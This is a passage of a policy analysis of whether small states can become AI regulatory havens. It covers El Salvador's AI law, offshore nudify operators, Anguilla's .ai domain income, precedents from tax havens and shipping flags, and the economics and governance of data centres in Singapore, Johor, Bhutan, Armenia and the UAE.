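| No liability when third parties misuse an AI tool | The company shows reasonable efforts to meet safety, ethical and operating standards |
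| No liability for the use of exported AI outside El Salvador | The company follows export law and international agreements |
| No restrictive licence terms on models, training data and outputs | Developers respect intellectual property, privacy and ethical use |

In *El Salvador Is the First Latin American Country to Regulate AI*, Ravia and Hammer (2025) interpret the country's AI law as an attempt to attract AI developers. They write that developers are not liable when third parties outside El Salvador misuse their tools. But the statute deals with misuse and exports separately, and it protects developers from liability for misuse only if they show reasonable efforts.

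To get the protections, a company must register with the National Artificial Intelligence Agency (ANIA) and follow any applicable technical rules. It must also tell people when AI made or influenced a decision about them, explain the decision and let them challenge it before a competent person. On this point El Salvador is stricter than the Maldives, which has no such law.

The agency's own rules are lighter. ANIA's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025) requires organisations to register if they let AI decide certain matters in areas such as health, credit and hiring. It exempts suppliers of general-purpose models and systems still in training. ANIA may not demand source code, model weights or raw training data, or order an outside audit of them. A company that breaks the rules first gets guidance and at least 60 days to fix the problem.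 If it doesn't, it gets a formal notice with technical help, and then an order. ANIA refers only serious and repeated violations to other authorities, although it can act at once if the danger is clear and imminent. Neither the law nor the rules set fines.

The law's ban on restrictive licences would worry a company that keeps its models closed. ANIA seems to have corrected this mistake in El Salvador's pitch to AI companies with rules issued that August, under which proprietary licences are fully valid and standard commercial restrictions are acceptable. But an agency's rules rank below a statute, so a Salvadoran court might not follow them.

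El Salvador is partly a rule-taker even here. A company certified under one of several foreign standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, is presumed to comply. The accepted standards also include the American NIST framework, although NIST issues no certificates for it.

El Salvador's Article 19 exempts AI companies from duties that other companies bear, which is one sign of a deliberate haven. However, its protection is limited. If a criminal in Spain uses a Salvadoran company's voice-cloning tool to defraud a pensioner there, the pensioner can usually sue the company in Spain, where Salvadoran law does not bind the courts. The protection would matter mainly if the company kept all its assets in El Salvador, because the pensioner would then need a Salvadoran court to collect the money. A large developer has assets in many countries, so it could not rely on this.

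El Salvador may also struggle to supply what developers need. Morrison Foerster's *El Salvador* (2026) found that ANIA was operating in August 2026 but had no website, only social-media pages. *El Salvador entre los países con menor preparación de la IA* (2026) cites a ranking by the UN's regional economic commission that puts the country among the least prepared for AI in Latin America.

The government has responded with public money and faster procedures. In September 2026 the legislature approved special rules for national AI and robotics projects, including data centres (Alegria, 2026, *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador*). The rules allow the state to award contracts directly under certain conditions and make it easier to hire foreign specialists. ANIA, which supervises AI companies, also decides which projects qualify for this favoured treatment.

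Washington has not objected. El Salvador is a member of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI and its supply chains, according to *Qué es Pax Silica y cómo beneficia a El Salvador con IA* (2026). Its membership is consistent with the premise that larger powers will tolerate a haven, at least while its companies do no visible harm in the United States.

### "Nudify" services and offshore companies

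More and more countries punish people who make or share AI-generated fake nudes, so the operators of "nudify" services have a strong reason to hide.

In October 2025 a teenager in New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, one of the best-known services for making fake nude images with AI. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the plaintiff's lawyers believe that people in Belarus run it. The same month, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

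The British Virgin Islands offer quick registration and a company register that shows the public little about owners. A lighter AI law was not what attracted ClothOff. American and Italian law still applied to the service, but the authorities had trouble finding anyone to punish. For a small app firm like this, the saving comes from a low chance of getting caught.

Operators can also register companies outside the classic offshore centres. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in 2024, the defendants included companies registered in Estonia and the United Kingdom. Estonia has let foreigners set up companies online for years, which is good for business but also lets people register there without ever visiting.

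The services are easier to reach through the companies they depend on for advertising, hosting and payments, most of which are large firms that have to obey American and European law. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company to stop it advertising nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram. By that summer, ten of the sites in the San Francisco case had gone offline or blocked users in California. The EU's ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. It gives regulators a clearer basis for acting against suppliers in Europe, though it won't help them find out who owns a company in the British Virgin Islands.

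### Anguilla earns from AI without a haven

Anguilla, with about 16,000 people, has made more visible revenue from AI than El Salvador without loosening any rule. It controls the internet domain ".ai", which it received in the 1990s because "AI" is its country code, and AI companies now pay to register addresses there. The government earned about $32 million from these registrations in 2023 and $39 million in 2024, almost a quarter of its revenue, or roughly $2,400 per resident.

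A company that buys a .ai name does not move to Anguilla, pay tax there or escape any law. Anguilla needs no engineers or data centres, because the American company Identity Digital has run the registry since 2025 for a share of the income. No larger power loses anything, so none has a reason to object. The EU did object to Anguilla's tax system, which has no income tax, and added the territory to its list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions in October 2022.

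Anguilla's income from .ai domain names could fall if AI companies stop wanting them, and other small states cannot copy this source of income because there is only one .ai. But because a registry can suspend names, Anguilla has the unusual power to refuse service to nudify sites that use .ai.

### Tax havens, flags and crypto centres

Offshore tax planning moves profits without moving staff, factories or customers. A corporate group can place a patent in a subsidiary in a zero-tax territory and have its other subsidiaries pay royalties to use it. The host territory earns registration fees and needs little more than lawyers, accountants and a filing office.

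Tax havens came under serious pressure when larger powers stopped trying to change the havens' tax rates and instead limited what they could offer. A 2010 American law made foreign banks report accounts held by Americans or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. More than 100 jurisdictions now exchange similar information. Under the 15% global minimum tax agreed in 2021, if a haven taxes a large company's profit at 5%, another country where the company operates can collect the remaining 10 percentage points, so the low rate saves the company nothing. But in January 2026 participating governments agreed to exempt American groups from the main parts of the system, which shows how much such pressure depends on the largest powers.

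Shipping is a closer parallel, because owners can choose which country's flag a ship flies, and international law puts a ship on the high seas mainly under that country's law. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage. A host does not need a large civil service, because a private company can run the registry. American companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries, much as Identity Digital runs Anguilla's .ai domain registry.

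In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled its oil along the French coast. European governments responded in 1982 with a joint system of port inspections. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship whatever its flag, and they inspect ships from poorly performing registries more often. This gave owners a reason to avoid the worst flags and the larger registries a reason to improve.

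Crypto centres are the most recent precedent. Malta passed three laws in 2018 to become a "blockchain island", and the exchange Binance said it would move there. Two years later Malta's financial regulator said it had never licensed Binance. Since the end of 2024, EU rules have let a crypto company with a Maltese licence operate across the EU, and other European regulators have complained that Malta approves companies too quickly.

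The Bahamas attracted a major company, the exchange FTX, which moved its headquarters there from Hong Kong in 2021, after the country passed a digital-assets law in 2020. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. The Bahamas extradited its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and a New York court sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The Bahamas passed a stricter law in 2024. El Salvador has also attracted a major company, the stablecoin company Tether, which announced in January 2025 that it would move its headquarters there after obtaining a licence.

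| Precedent | What moves | Why it worked | What brought pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | Profits, on paper | Secrecy and low rates | Information exchange; minimum tax |
| Flags of convenience | A ship's registration | The flag state's law applies at sea | Port inspections |
| Crypto centres | Headquarters and licences | Customers can trade online from anywhere | Collapses; prosecutions in customers' countries |
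| AI havens | Registration, hosting or training | Weak enforcement, or a rule tied to territory | Law in the customer's country; export licences for chips |

AI most resembles shipping, because AI products have to reach customers in countries with strict rules, just as ships have to enter those countries' ports. But a port inspector can board a ship and inspect its engine, while a European regulator may be unable to tell how a foreign company trained its model.

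A large AI developer also needs far more from its host than a shipping company or an exchange does, and favorable law is the least scarce of those needs. The Bahamas could easily house FTX's headquarters, which was a group of people with laptops. A leading AI developer needs thousands of advanced chips, which most small states can import only on terms set by the US government.

Havens are more plausible for hosting existing models than for developing new ones. Anyone can copy an open-weight model to a rented server in a country with no AI law and strip out its safeguards. That takes no frontier data centre or research team, and a larger power might not notice until somebody used the model for harm. Tax havens and shipping registries became big businesses because respectable companies wanted them. The main customers for this hosting would be people whom respectable hosts turn away, so the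 country would earn little and attract a lot of attention.

### Does strict regulation drive companies away?

ACT, an association of app developers, warns in *Antitrust at a Crossroads* that capital and talent "will migrate to more innovation-friendly jurisdictions" if American lawmakers follow the EU. OpenAI told the British government in April 2025 that companies decide where to train models partly based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance. The UK was then consulting on copyright and AI, and OpenAI wanted a broad exception for training.

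Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks such warnings serve the companies that make them. Abiri calls the belief behind them the "low drag" assumption, that rules slow innovation so much that dropping them is worthwhile, and argues that clear rules often speed companies up. Firms in the UK's financial sandbox, for instance, raised 15% more money. IBM reported that adopting common standards for tracking data cut the time needed to clear third-party data by 58%.

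Abiri's evidence is weaker for AI than for finance. IBM was reporting on its own programme, and a sandbox admits only firms the regulator accepts. Abiri also presents as evidence on AI regulation a survey about digital assets, in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can be costly, citing the 90% of small American banks that reported higher compliance costs after the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

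*Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a trap for large powers, in which each drops its safeguards to get ahead, rivals quickly catch up, and all are left with more dangerous technology. A small haven has different incentives. If El Salvador shields a developer whose tool causes harm in Mexico, El Salvador keeps the jobs and fees while Mexicans suffer most of the harm. Deregulation can therefore be bad for the world, or even for the United States, without being bad for the host. The effect on the host depends on whether it gets the jobs and fees, and whether its neighbours retaliate.

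Yew and colleagues raise a different problem for havens, because a company has cheaper ways than relocating to reduce its duties under the AI Act. They study "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. A company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption or get its product into a category with lighter duties. For example, it could describe commercial work as scientific research, or present a tool for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

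Only some tactics for staying outside the EU AI Act's scope depend on location. A company could run its AI abroad and have a person there turn the output into a recommendation, then argue that only a human judgment had entered the EU. The Act's recital on output from foreign systems makes that argument risky. Google made a similar argument in the United States, that an Illinois law on biometric data did not cover processing on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because the photographs came from people in Illinois. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that few cases of companies avoiding the AI Act have been documented so far, so most of their examples come from other fields of law.

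Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) explain in *AI regulation* that governments have to trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of overlapping laws. If each country's AI law stops at its border, companies can move to the laxest country. If each country applies its law to everyone who serves its people, moving no longer helps, but a company then has to satisfy dozens of laws. Lancieri and colleagues expect some governments to form clubs with shared rules, but think that conflicting interests will also push countries towards isolation.

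For small states, losing access to AI products may be a more immediate danger than companies moving away, because a company can easily drop a small market with an unusual AI law. In July 2024, Meta withheld a new model from the much larger EU market, blaming unpredictable regulation, but kept its staff and offices in Europe.

### Stated intentions and observed moves

Tran cites a 2022 survey by the German initiative appliedAI in which half of the AI start-ups believed that the AI Act would slow innovation in Europe and 16% were considering either giving up AI development or relocating abroad. The start-ups were reacting to a draft, as the Act became law two years later. The 16% also combines two very different answers, so it is unclear how many were considering a move.

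In evidence cited by Abiri, the British industry group Tech Nation told a parliamentary committee that 43% of founders in a survey were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the UK. Tech Nation described an exodus to the United States and mentioned shortages of investment and specialised talent. The UK had no general AI law, so stricter AI rules cannot explain much of the interest in leaving. Most of these founders lacked what a very large economy offers, so they were not looking for a small state with light rules.

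Even public threats to leave are poor predictors of whether a company will. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI opened an office in Dublin that year.

Observed moves are even scarcer. El Salvador has the strongest legal offer, so it should have the most arrivals, and two are on record for 2026. News Millenium's *Impulsan desarrollo de inteligencia artificial desde América Latina* (2026) reports that C² Labs, an AI research company, began operating there in August. The company described it as its first base in Latin America and said it wanted to strengthen the region's capacity to develop technology. TicoNeural, a Costa Rican firm, opened an office in San Salvador to serve corporate clients across the country, according to El Financiero's *Firma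 costarricense de IA inicia operaciones en El Salvador*. C² Labs might value the legal protections, but its announced reasons do not include them, and neither company is known to have left a stricter country to escape its rules.

Two small companies in one country are too few to show whether light rules attract AI firms. Successful arbitrage may also be hard to detect, since a company has no reason to announce that it moved to avoid safety duties. But a large developer could not hide a new headquarters or training site, and none is publicly known to have moved either to a small state for lighter AI rules.

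El Salvador could easily supply better evidence. Companies have to register with ANIA to get the Article 19 protections, and foreign companies can do so through a representative without setting up locally. The law also requires ANIA to report on its work every year and publicise information about it. If the agency published how many companies had registered, where they came from and how many had hired anyone in El Salvador, other small states could see what the country had gained from the protections.

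## Where computing power is built

Unlike a company registration, a data centre needs a site, a power line and thousands of chips before it earns anything. Owners weigh these needs along with the host country's AI law, but there is little sign that the law matters much. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), which models where companies should build, lists 24 major data-centre countries, selected by capacity and expected growth in demand. Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway are the only ones with fewer than ten million people. The EU AI Act binds the first four, and Norway is due to adopt it. This evidence is limited, because companies built much of the capacity before the Act existed and the list omits Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Still, none of the five attracted data centres by offering lighter AI rules than its neighbours.

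### Thirty countries with AI chips

A 2024 study by Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wú and Zoe Hawkins counted 39 countries with public cloud regions, 30 of them with AI chips. A cloud region is a group of data centres where customers can rent computing power. Gomes reports that the United States and China together had 49 regions with AI chips, and the other 28 countries had 52. The study calls countries with chips good enough for training "Compute North" and those whose chips mainly suit running finished models "Compute South". The rest are the "Compute Desert", made up of nine countries with cloud regions but no AI chips and roughly 150 with no region at all. *The geography of AI compute*, from the OECD, describes a 2023 pilot count that found cloud chips fit for training in only 13 OECD countries.

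Counting regions treats a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands, and it misses clusters that companies keep for their own use. Power capacity is a better measure. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) finds 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity worldwide in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. The ten largest national markets had 93%, leaving about one gigawatt for all other countries combined. *AI energy use*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the world total at about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, though the two figures come from different methods.

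Small African states start with very little computing power. Africa has more than 140 large data centres, including 64 in South Africa and 28 in Nigeria, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). The paper concludes that reliable electricity often determines where global companies are willing to build.

### What cheap electricity is worth

A site that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 gigawatt-hours in a year. That electricity costs about $44 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and $131 million at 15 cents. Epoch AI estimates the full yearly cost of a large American AI data centre, including the chips, at $8.5 million per megawatt. Servers make up 60% of that total, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI modelled a one-gigawatt site, so the table's figures rely on costs falling in proportion to a site's size.

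| 100-megawatt site | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour | $43.8 million |
| Electricity at 15 cents | $131.4 million |
| Difference | $87.6 million |
| Servers | about $510 million |
| All costs, with electricity at 8.34 cents | about $850 million |

Tripling the electricity price therefore adds about a sixth of what the servers cost, or a tenth of the total. The real difference is probably smaller, because data centres rarely run at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity and that cooling and other overheads add 14% to its consumption, which would cut the difference to about $71 million. Replacing the chips after three years instead of seven matters far more, raising the yearly cost of a 100-megawatt site by about $600 million.

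Electricity prices matter more to companies that build data centres and rent out space, because their tenants pay for the chips. McKinsey compared the lifetime cost of building and running these data centres, excluding chips. London was the most expensive, at close to $380 per megawatt-hour, against roughly $200 in parts of China, and electricity prices explained nearly 60% of the difference. A country with cheap hydropower therefore appeals more to data-centre landlords than to companies like Microsoft that buy their own chips.

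### Connections, chips, money and tax

Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, published in June 2026, finds that the time it takes to get power matters most, ahead of energy prices and tax incentives. In its financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, equal to nearly six years of the savings from cheap electricity shown in the table. This finding supports the report's case for faster building in the United States and allied countries, which is a reason for some caution, but a late site does lose revenue while its expensive chips go out of date.

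A small government cannot add a power station quickly, even if it can issue permits fast. Peak demand in Mauritius is a little over 500 megawatts, so a single 100-megawatt data centre would add about a fifth to it. IFP, an American think tank, argued in 2024 that a lack of electricity at home was also leading AI firms to look overseas, and cited Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, a technology company in the UAE.

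A site also needs chips, and without an American export licence it may have power but no chips to use it. Financing costs can also matter more than electricity prices. On Epoch AI's figures, a 100-megawatt site needs about $3.8 billion up front. If the owner borrowed all of it, each extra percentage point of interest would add about $38 million to the first year's costs. Lenders who wanted three more points to cover the risks of an unfamiliar country would add about $114 million, more than the cheapest electricity could save. Large cloud companies avoid much of this extra interest because they can borrow against their worldwide business, which a local company in Kigali cannot do.

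The evidence on whether tax breaks attract data centres is mixed. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) lists long-standing fiscal incentives, along with renewable power and good cooling conditions, among the reasons AI data centres cluster in Virginia, Texas, Ohio and North Carolina. This is compatible with Carnegie's ranking, because a tax break can decide between two American states with similar grids without being enough to move a project to the Indian Ocean. Most American states already exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, so a small country that offers the same exemption only matches them.

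### Training and running models need different sites

Training can be done almost anywhere with enough power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, says a training run lasts weeks or months and needs the outside network mainly to bring in data, so the site need not be near a large city. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates training as the hardest kind of AI work to move. Both claims are right because the owner can choose from many sites but usually has to keep the chips together, since they work in step and constantly exchange results. Ten small countries with ten megawatts each therefore cannot easily replace one site with 100 megawatts.

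| | Training a large model | Running a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Very large supply in one place | Can start with a few megawatts |
| Distance from users | Hardly matters | Matters for voice, robots and other quick responses |
| Cables | Enough to bring in the data | Fast, reliable links at all times |
| Law that counts most | Copyright where the training happens | The law where the users are |

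In 2023 it was still plausible that small states could host the training of the most capable AI models. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) repeated an estimate that this training needed a data centre of at least about ten megawatts, and argued that many sites in the Global South met that threshold. The threshold is now out of date. The Carnegie Endowment expects even the gigawatt-scale projects planned in France and Australia to match, at best, what industry leaders built years earlier. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts of AI demand would use about half of France's generating capacity and 90% of the United Kingdom's. Small states can still train modest models for their own languages, but apart from the richest Gulf states they cannot host the largest training runs.

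Running models is the more realistic business, although the need to be close to users is easy to exaggerate. A signal from Nairobi can reach Europe and return in a fraction of a second, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to write its answer. Strict data rules may be a stronger reason to run models locally. Rwanda's limits on storing personal data abroad, for example, give a hospital's supplier a reason to rent servers in Kigali, which could attract a data centre.

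Lighter AI law gives a data centre's owner little advantage, because most AI law, copyright aside, applies based on where the customers are rather than where the servers are. The EU AI Act, for example, does not cover a model just because it runs on a machine in Europe. The rules that affect where data centres are built are those on land, electricity and water, as Singapore has found.

### Singapore's ration and Johor's boom

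Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, after a decade of building had strained its land, water and electricity. It has since released capacity in small amounts. Its second tender opened in December 2025 and drew more than 20 proposals, according to Xinhua's *Singapore allocates 200MW data center capacity to 4 operators* (2026). In August 2026 the government provisionally gave 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. All four promised to get more than half of their power from green sources. The government will wait 18 to 24 months before deciding whether to hold another round.

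Singapore also moved in October 2026 to regulate data-centre efficiency by law and make operators' clean-energy pledges binding, according to Eco-Business' *Singapore sets Southeast Asia's first binding data centre rules*. In June, the committees behind its Economic Strategy Review had advised it to become a hub for developing and deploying AI solutions rather than compete to build the largest models or data centres (Xinhua's *Singapore targets global leadership in AI solutions* (2026)). The government still presents the 200-megawatt data-centre expansion as a way to strengthen the country as an AI hub (Koh's *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (2026)). These positions are compatible because hospitals and banks that use AI need some computing power nearby but not a giant training site.

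Singapore's pause on building data centres is the closest thing to an experiment on why companies build them where they do. Companies that could not build in Singapore went across the strait to Johor, in southern Malaysia, which gained $35 billion in investment, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). The investors included Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba. Neither country had a general AI law during the pause, so a difference in AI rules cannot explain the move. Johor offered land, power and permits close to Singapore's customers and cables.

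The property consultancy JLL estimates that Johor's planned capacity will reach 7,000 megawatts, eight times the current level and 35 times what Singapore has just allocated. Malaysia's central bank calculates that a 50-megawatt data centre can use as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200. At that rate, 7,000 megawatts would use the electricity of about three million households, in a state of roughly four million people. Some planned sites may never open, and others will not run at full capacity, but grid planners have to prepare for them.

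So far Johor's data centres use less water than the public debate suggests. The state has approved about 21 million litres of treated water a day for 19 operating data centres, or 1.05% of its average output, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026). Developers had asked for 73 million litres (Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026)). If water use grew eightfold along with capacity, it would take more than 8% of current output. To prevent that, the state banned two water-intensive types of data centre in late 2025, which could need up to 50 million litres a day. One Chinese operator says it cools its site with treated wastewater.

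Protests over a data-centre complex in southern Johor in 2026 were the first of their kind in Malaysia. A federal minister told parliament in October that states sometimes approve such projects without considering the available water supply (Alhadjri (2026), in *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). Local objections matter to investors because they cause delays. JLL lists them, along with grid connections and equipment, among the factors that held up 57% of projects worldwide by at least three months in 2025. An analyst at Savills, another property consultancy, already sees more interest in Thailand. Johor may lose projects for the same reasons that Singapore did.

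### Bhutan's offer

Bhutan, with fewer than a million people, offers hydropower and a special zone. Its prime minister, Tshering Tobgay, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Gelephu Mindfulness City, a planned economic centre near the Indian border, would have autonomy in governance, legislation and the judiciary. He called it an "institutional blank slate" (Bhutan News Network's *From UN Sales Pitch to Reality* (2026)). The zone could use that autonomy to offer light AI rules, but Bhutan has mostly advertised clean energy.

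The city's authority signed a letter of intent on 20 June 2026 with SATO Technologies, a small Canadian company, for an AI data centre. Bhutan News Network's *GMC collaborates with Canadian tech corp* (2026) reports that the letter reserves 100 megawatts of firm power for a project that would start at 5 megawatts and could expand to 500. Both sides aim to finish the contracts within 12 months, but the project depends on financing that SATO does not yet have. The company's only site is a 20-megawatt bitcoin mine in Québec, and it reported falling revenue and a net loss in early 2026, so only the 5-megawatt first phase looks within its reach.

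Bhutan's rivers run low in winter, when it has had to import electricity from India, so reliable year-round hydropower for data centres may cost more than the summer surplus suggests. Eco-Business' *The growing Himalayan risks in Bhutan’s hydropower ties with India* describes the dams as crucial to the economy but also a source of debt, and recent floods in Nepal have drawn attention to the risk of flood damage. The data centres' main customers would be in India, and Indian law would apply to what they do with the AI models.

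Bhutan's AI platform will initially run on foreign AI services. Shareef explains that moving it to chips inside the country depends on funding, and that global cloud companies remain the fallback. This order makes sense for a small government because it can learn what its ministries need before buying hardware. But even if SATO's data centre opens, the platform would need a contract that reserves some of the centre's chips.

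### Armenia and the Emirates

Armenia negotiated a share of the computing power at a foreign-owned data centre. On 8 August 2026 Firebird, an American company, opened the centre in the town of Hrazdan with 6,144 advanced Nvidia chips and 15 megawatts of power. ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the site reserves 20% of its computing power for local users and leaves the rest to foreign companies, including the American search firm Perplexity. The local share equals about 1,200 chips, which is a lot for a country of three million people.

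Constantin (2026) argues in *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* that the licence matters more than the number of chips. Firebird, the company behind the factory, received the licence in November 2025 and opened the factory about nine months later. During a visit by Vice President JD Vance in February 2026, the company and the US government announced an expansion to $4 billion and about 50,000 chips. The target is now more than 70,000 chips and 300 megawatts by the end of 2027, twenty times the capacity that opened in August. Running at full power all year, 300 megawatts would use 2.6 terawatt-hours, more than a quarter of the roughly nine that Armenia generates annually. To supply that by 2027, the country would probably need new power stations or more gas, most of which it buys from Russia.

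The UAE has the money and energy that Armenia and Bhutan lack. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners plan a campus there of up to five gigawatts, called Stargate UAE, and said in 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026. Water is the harder problem. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* that a cluster of only 1,024 chips with evaporative cooling would use 34 million litres a year in the UAE. Immersion cooling, which puts the machines in a non-conducting liquid, would cut that by 98%. The country already gets 42% of its drinking water from desalination, which uses a great deal of energy, so data centres that use a lot of water would need power for desalination as well as for their machines.

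In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. In April Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the worldwide build-out but could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A small state that hosts a large share of a region's computing power gives its enemies another reason to attack it.

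### What the host gains and pays

Only a small part of what a data centre costs goes to the host country. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt American site costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, or about $90 million for 100 megawatts. On its assumptions, about $59 million of that pays for electricity, and the other $31 million pays for maintenance, wages, property and payroll taxes, and water. Most of the rest of the $850 million total annual cost for 100 megawatts pays for chips and other equipment, which a small state has to import. The host can also tax the owner's profits, unless it gave up that tax to attract the project.

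Data centres create few permanent jobs. Syed and colleagues cite a $300 million US government investment in Africa Data Centres that created 31.3 megawatts of capacity and about 100 direct jobs, or $3 million per job. Construction employs many more people, but only for a year or two. The Malaysian state of Selangor now requires 30% local content in areas such as cooling systems and chip design, because its investment councillor found that earlier projects had "delivered limited spillover to the local economy".

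However, the host country has to supply the electricity. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, more than all its urban homes. Other users may pay for part of the new grid, and they have to cover the remaining cost if the data centre closes early. A closure can come quickly in a country that depends on foreign chips, because a change to American export licences can stop the owner from replacing them.

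A government that needs AI only for its own ministries may do better to rent computing power abroad. Syed and colleagues calculate that the same cluster emits 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's grid and 412 tonnes on Sweden's. The ministries would lose some control over their data, but they could run the most sensitive work on a few local servers.

### Does the host gain a say over the models?

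Lehdonvirta told TIME that if the infrastructure that trains or runs an AI system is on a country's territory, "then you can enforce compliance". The 2023 paper on apparent bystanders similarly argued that data centres could give Global South countries influence over the governance of the most dangerous AI. Both are right about a host country's legal power, which includes cutting off the electricity as a last resort.

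A state that hosts a data centre has power over it, but that power is hard to use. An inspector in Hrazdan, Armenia, would see only racks of machines, because the customers log in from San Francisco and may encrypt their work. The state would have to ask the operator what is running, and the operator may not know. If the state banned a particular model, the customer could copy it to another country the same day. Banning a training run would have more effect, because the customer would have to find thousands of available chips elsewhere, but few small states host such runs. Cutting off the electricity would stop every customer's software, including any used by hospitals.

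A host state can best set terms before construction, and only if several companies want the site. Singapore had more than 20 proposals for four places, so it could demand green power and efficient equipment. It could also have set conditions on AI, such as requiring operators to check who their customers are and report very large training runs, but neither Singapore nor any other small host is known to have done so. Bhutan, with one struggling partner, could not have insisted on much. Armenia got a fifth of the computing power for its own users, which is probably worth more to it than a veto it could not enforce, but it is not known to have any say over what Firebird's foreign customers run on the rest.

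## Hold-outs and global coordination

No binding worldwide agreement on AI exists yet, so no country can hold out against one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the main international instruments and finds only one binding text, the Council of Europe's convention, which still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect. Researchers have drafted much stronger agreements, and any such agreement needs a way to deal with states that refuse to join.

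A small state outside an agreement matters to other countries if the dangerous activity can happen there and its effects can reach them without being blocked at their borders. An island with no data centre could refuse every AI treaty without making anyone else less safe. A haven that only registers companies might earn good fees and be almost as harmless. A country with thousands of advanced chips, such as Armenia, could make others less safe by staying out.

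### Weakest link, sum of efforts and best effort

The damage one absent state can do also depends on how countries' efforts combine. In many problems the efforts add up. According to *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (2024), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other cases in 1983, one in which the weakest member determines the result for everyone and one in which the best single effort does.

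Suppose three countries put efforts of 8, 6 and 1 into making AI safe. If safety depends on the weakest effort, everyone gets a level of 1. If the efforts add up, the level is 15, and if only the largest effort counts, it is 8. If the third country raises its effort from 1 to 6, safety rises to 6 in the first case and by a third, to 20, in the second, but stays at 8 in the last.

A hold-out's incentives also depend on whether the outcome is set by the lowest effort or by the total. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), which uses economic games to test teams of AI agents, includes a weakest-link game for ten players. Each chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the group's lowest effort minus their own. If all choose 10, each earns 10. If one chooses 0, that player earns nothing and the other nine lose 10 each, so players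 who trust each other have no reason to shirk. Where efforts add up, a hold-out gets most of the benefit of the others' efforts without contributing. A real AI haven has more reason to shirk than a player in the weakest-link game, because it collects fees while much of the harm falls abroad.

AI risks fall into different groups on this test.

| Risk | How efforts combine | What the activity needs | Effect of one small hold-out |
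|---|---|---|---|
| Training the most capable models | Weakest link, among places that can get the chips | Thousands of scarce chips and a large power supply | Large if the chips reach it, otherwise almost none |
| Misuse of openly released models | Weakest link at release, then mostly the sum of defences | Ordinary servers, or a good home computer for small models | Small, because the same files are available everywhere |
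| Theft of model weights | Weakest link, among places that store a copy | A copy and a few servers | Large if it stores a copy or shelters the thieves |
| Everyday consumer harms | Sum of national efforts | Ordinary hardware | Mostly on its own residents |

People who treat AI training as a weakest-link problem do so because they fear superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that it would threaten everyone wherever it was built. Even if they are right, few countries can be the weak link. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly assumes an American lead of seven months. If both countries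 stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. That country would already have strong AI companies, which a small state like Mauritius lacks. Such a state becomes the weak link only if a developer brings chips there or uses chips already there.

Once a developer releases an open model by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall it. One release anywhere is enough to make a dangerous model available worldwide, but only a developer that can train such a model can release it. After a release, a small state with no AI law adds little to the danger, because criminals can run the same files in any country. Each country's defences, such as quick repairs to vulnerable software, still reduce the total harm.

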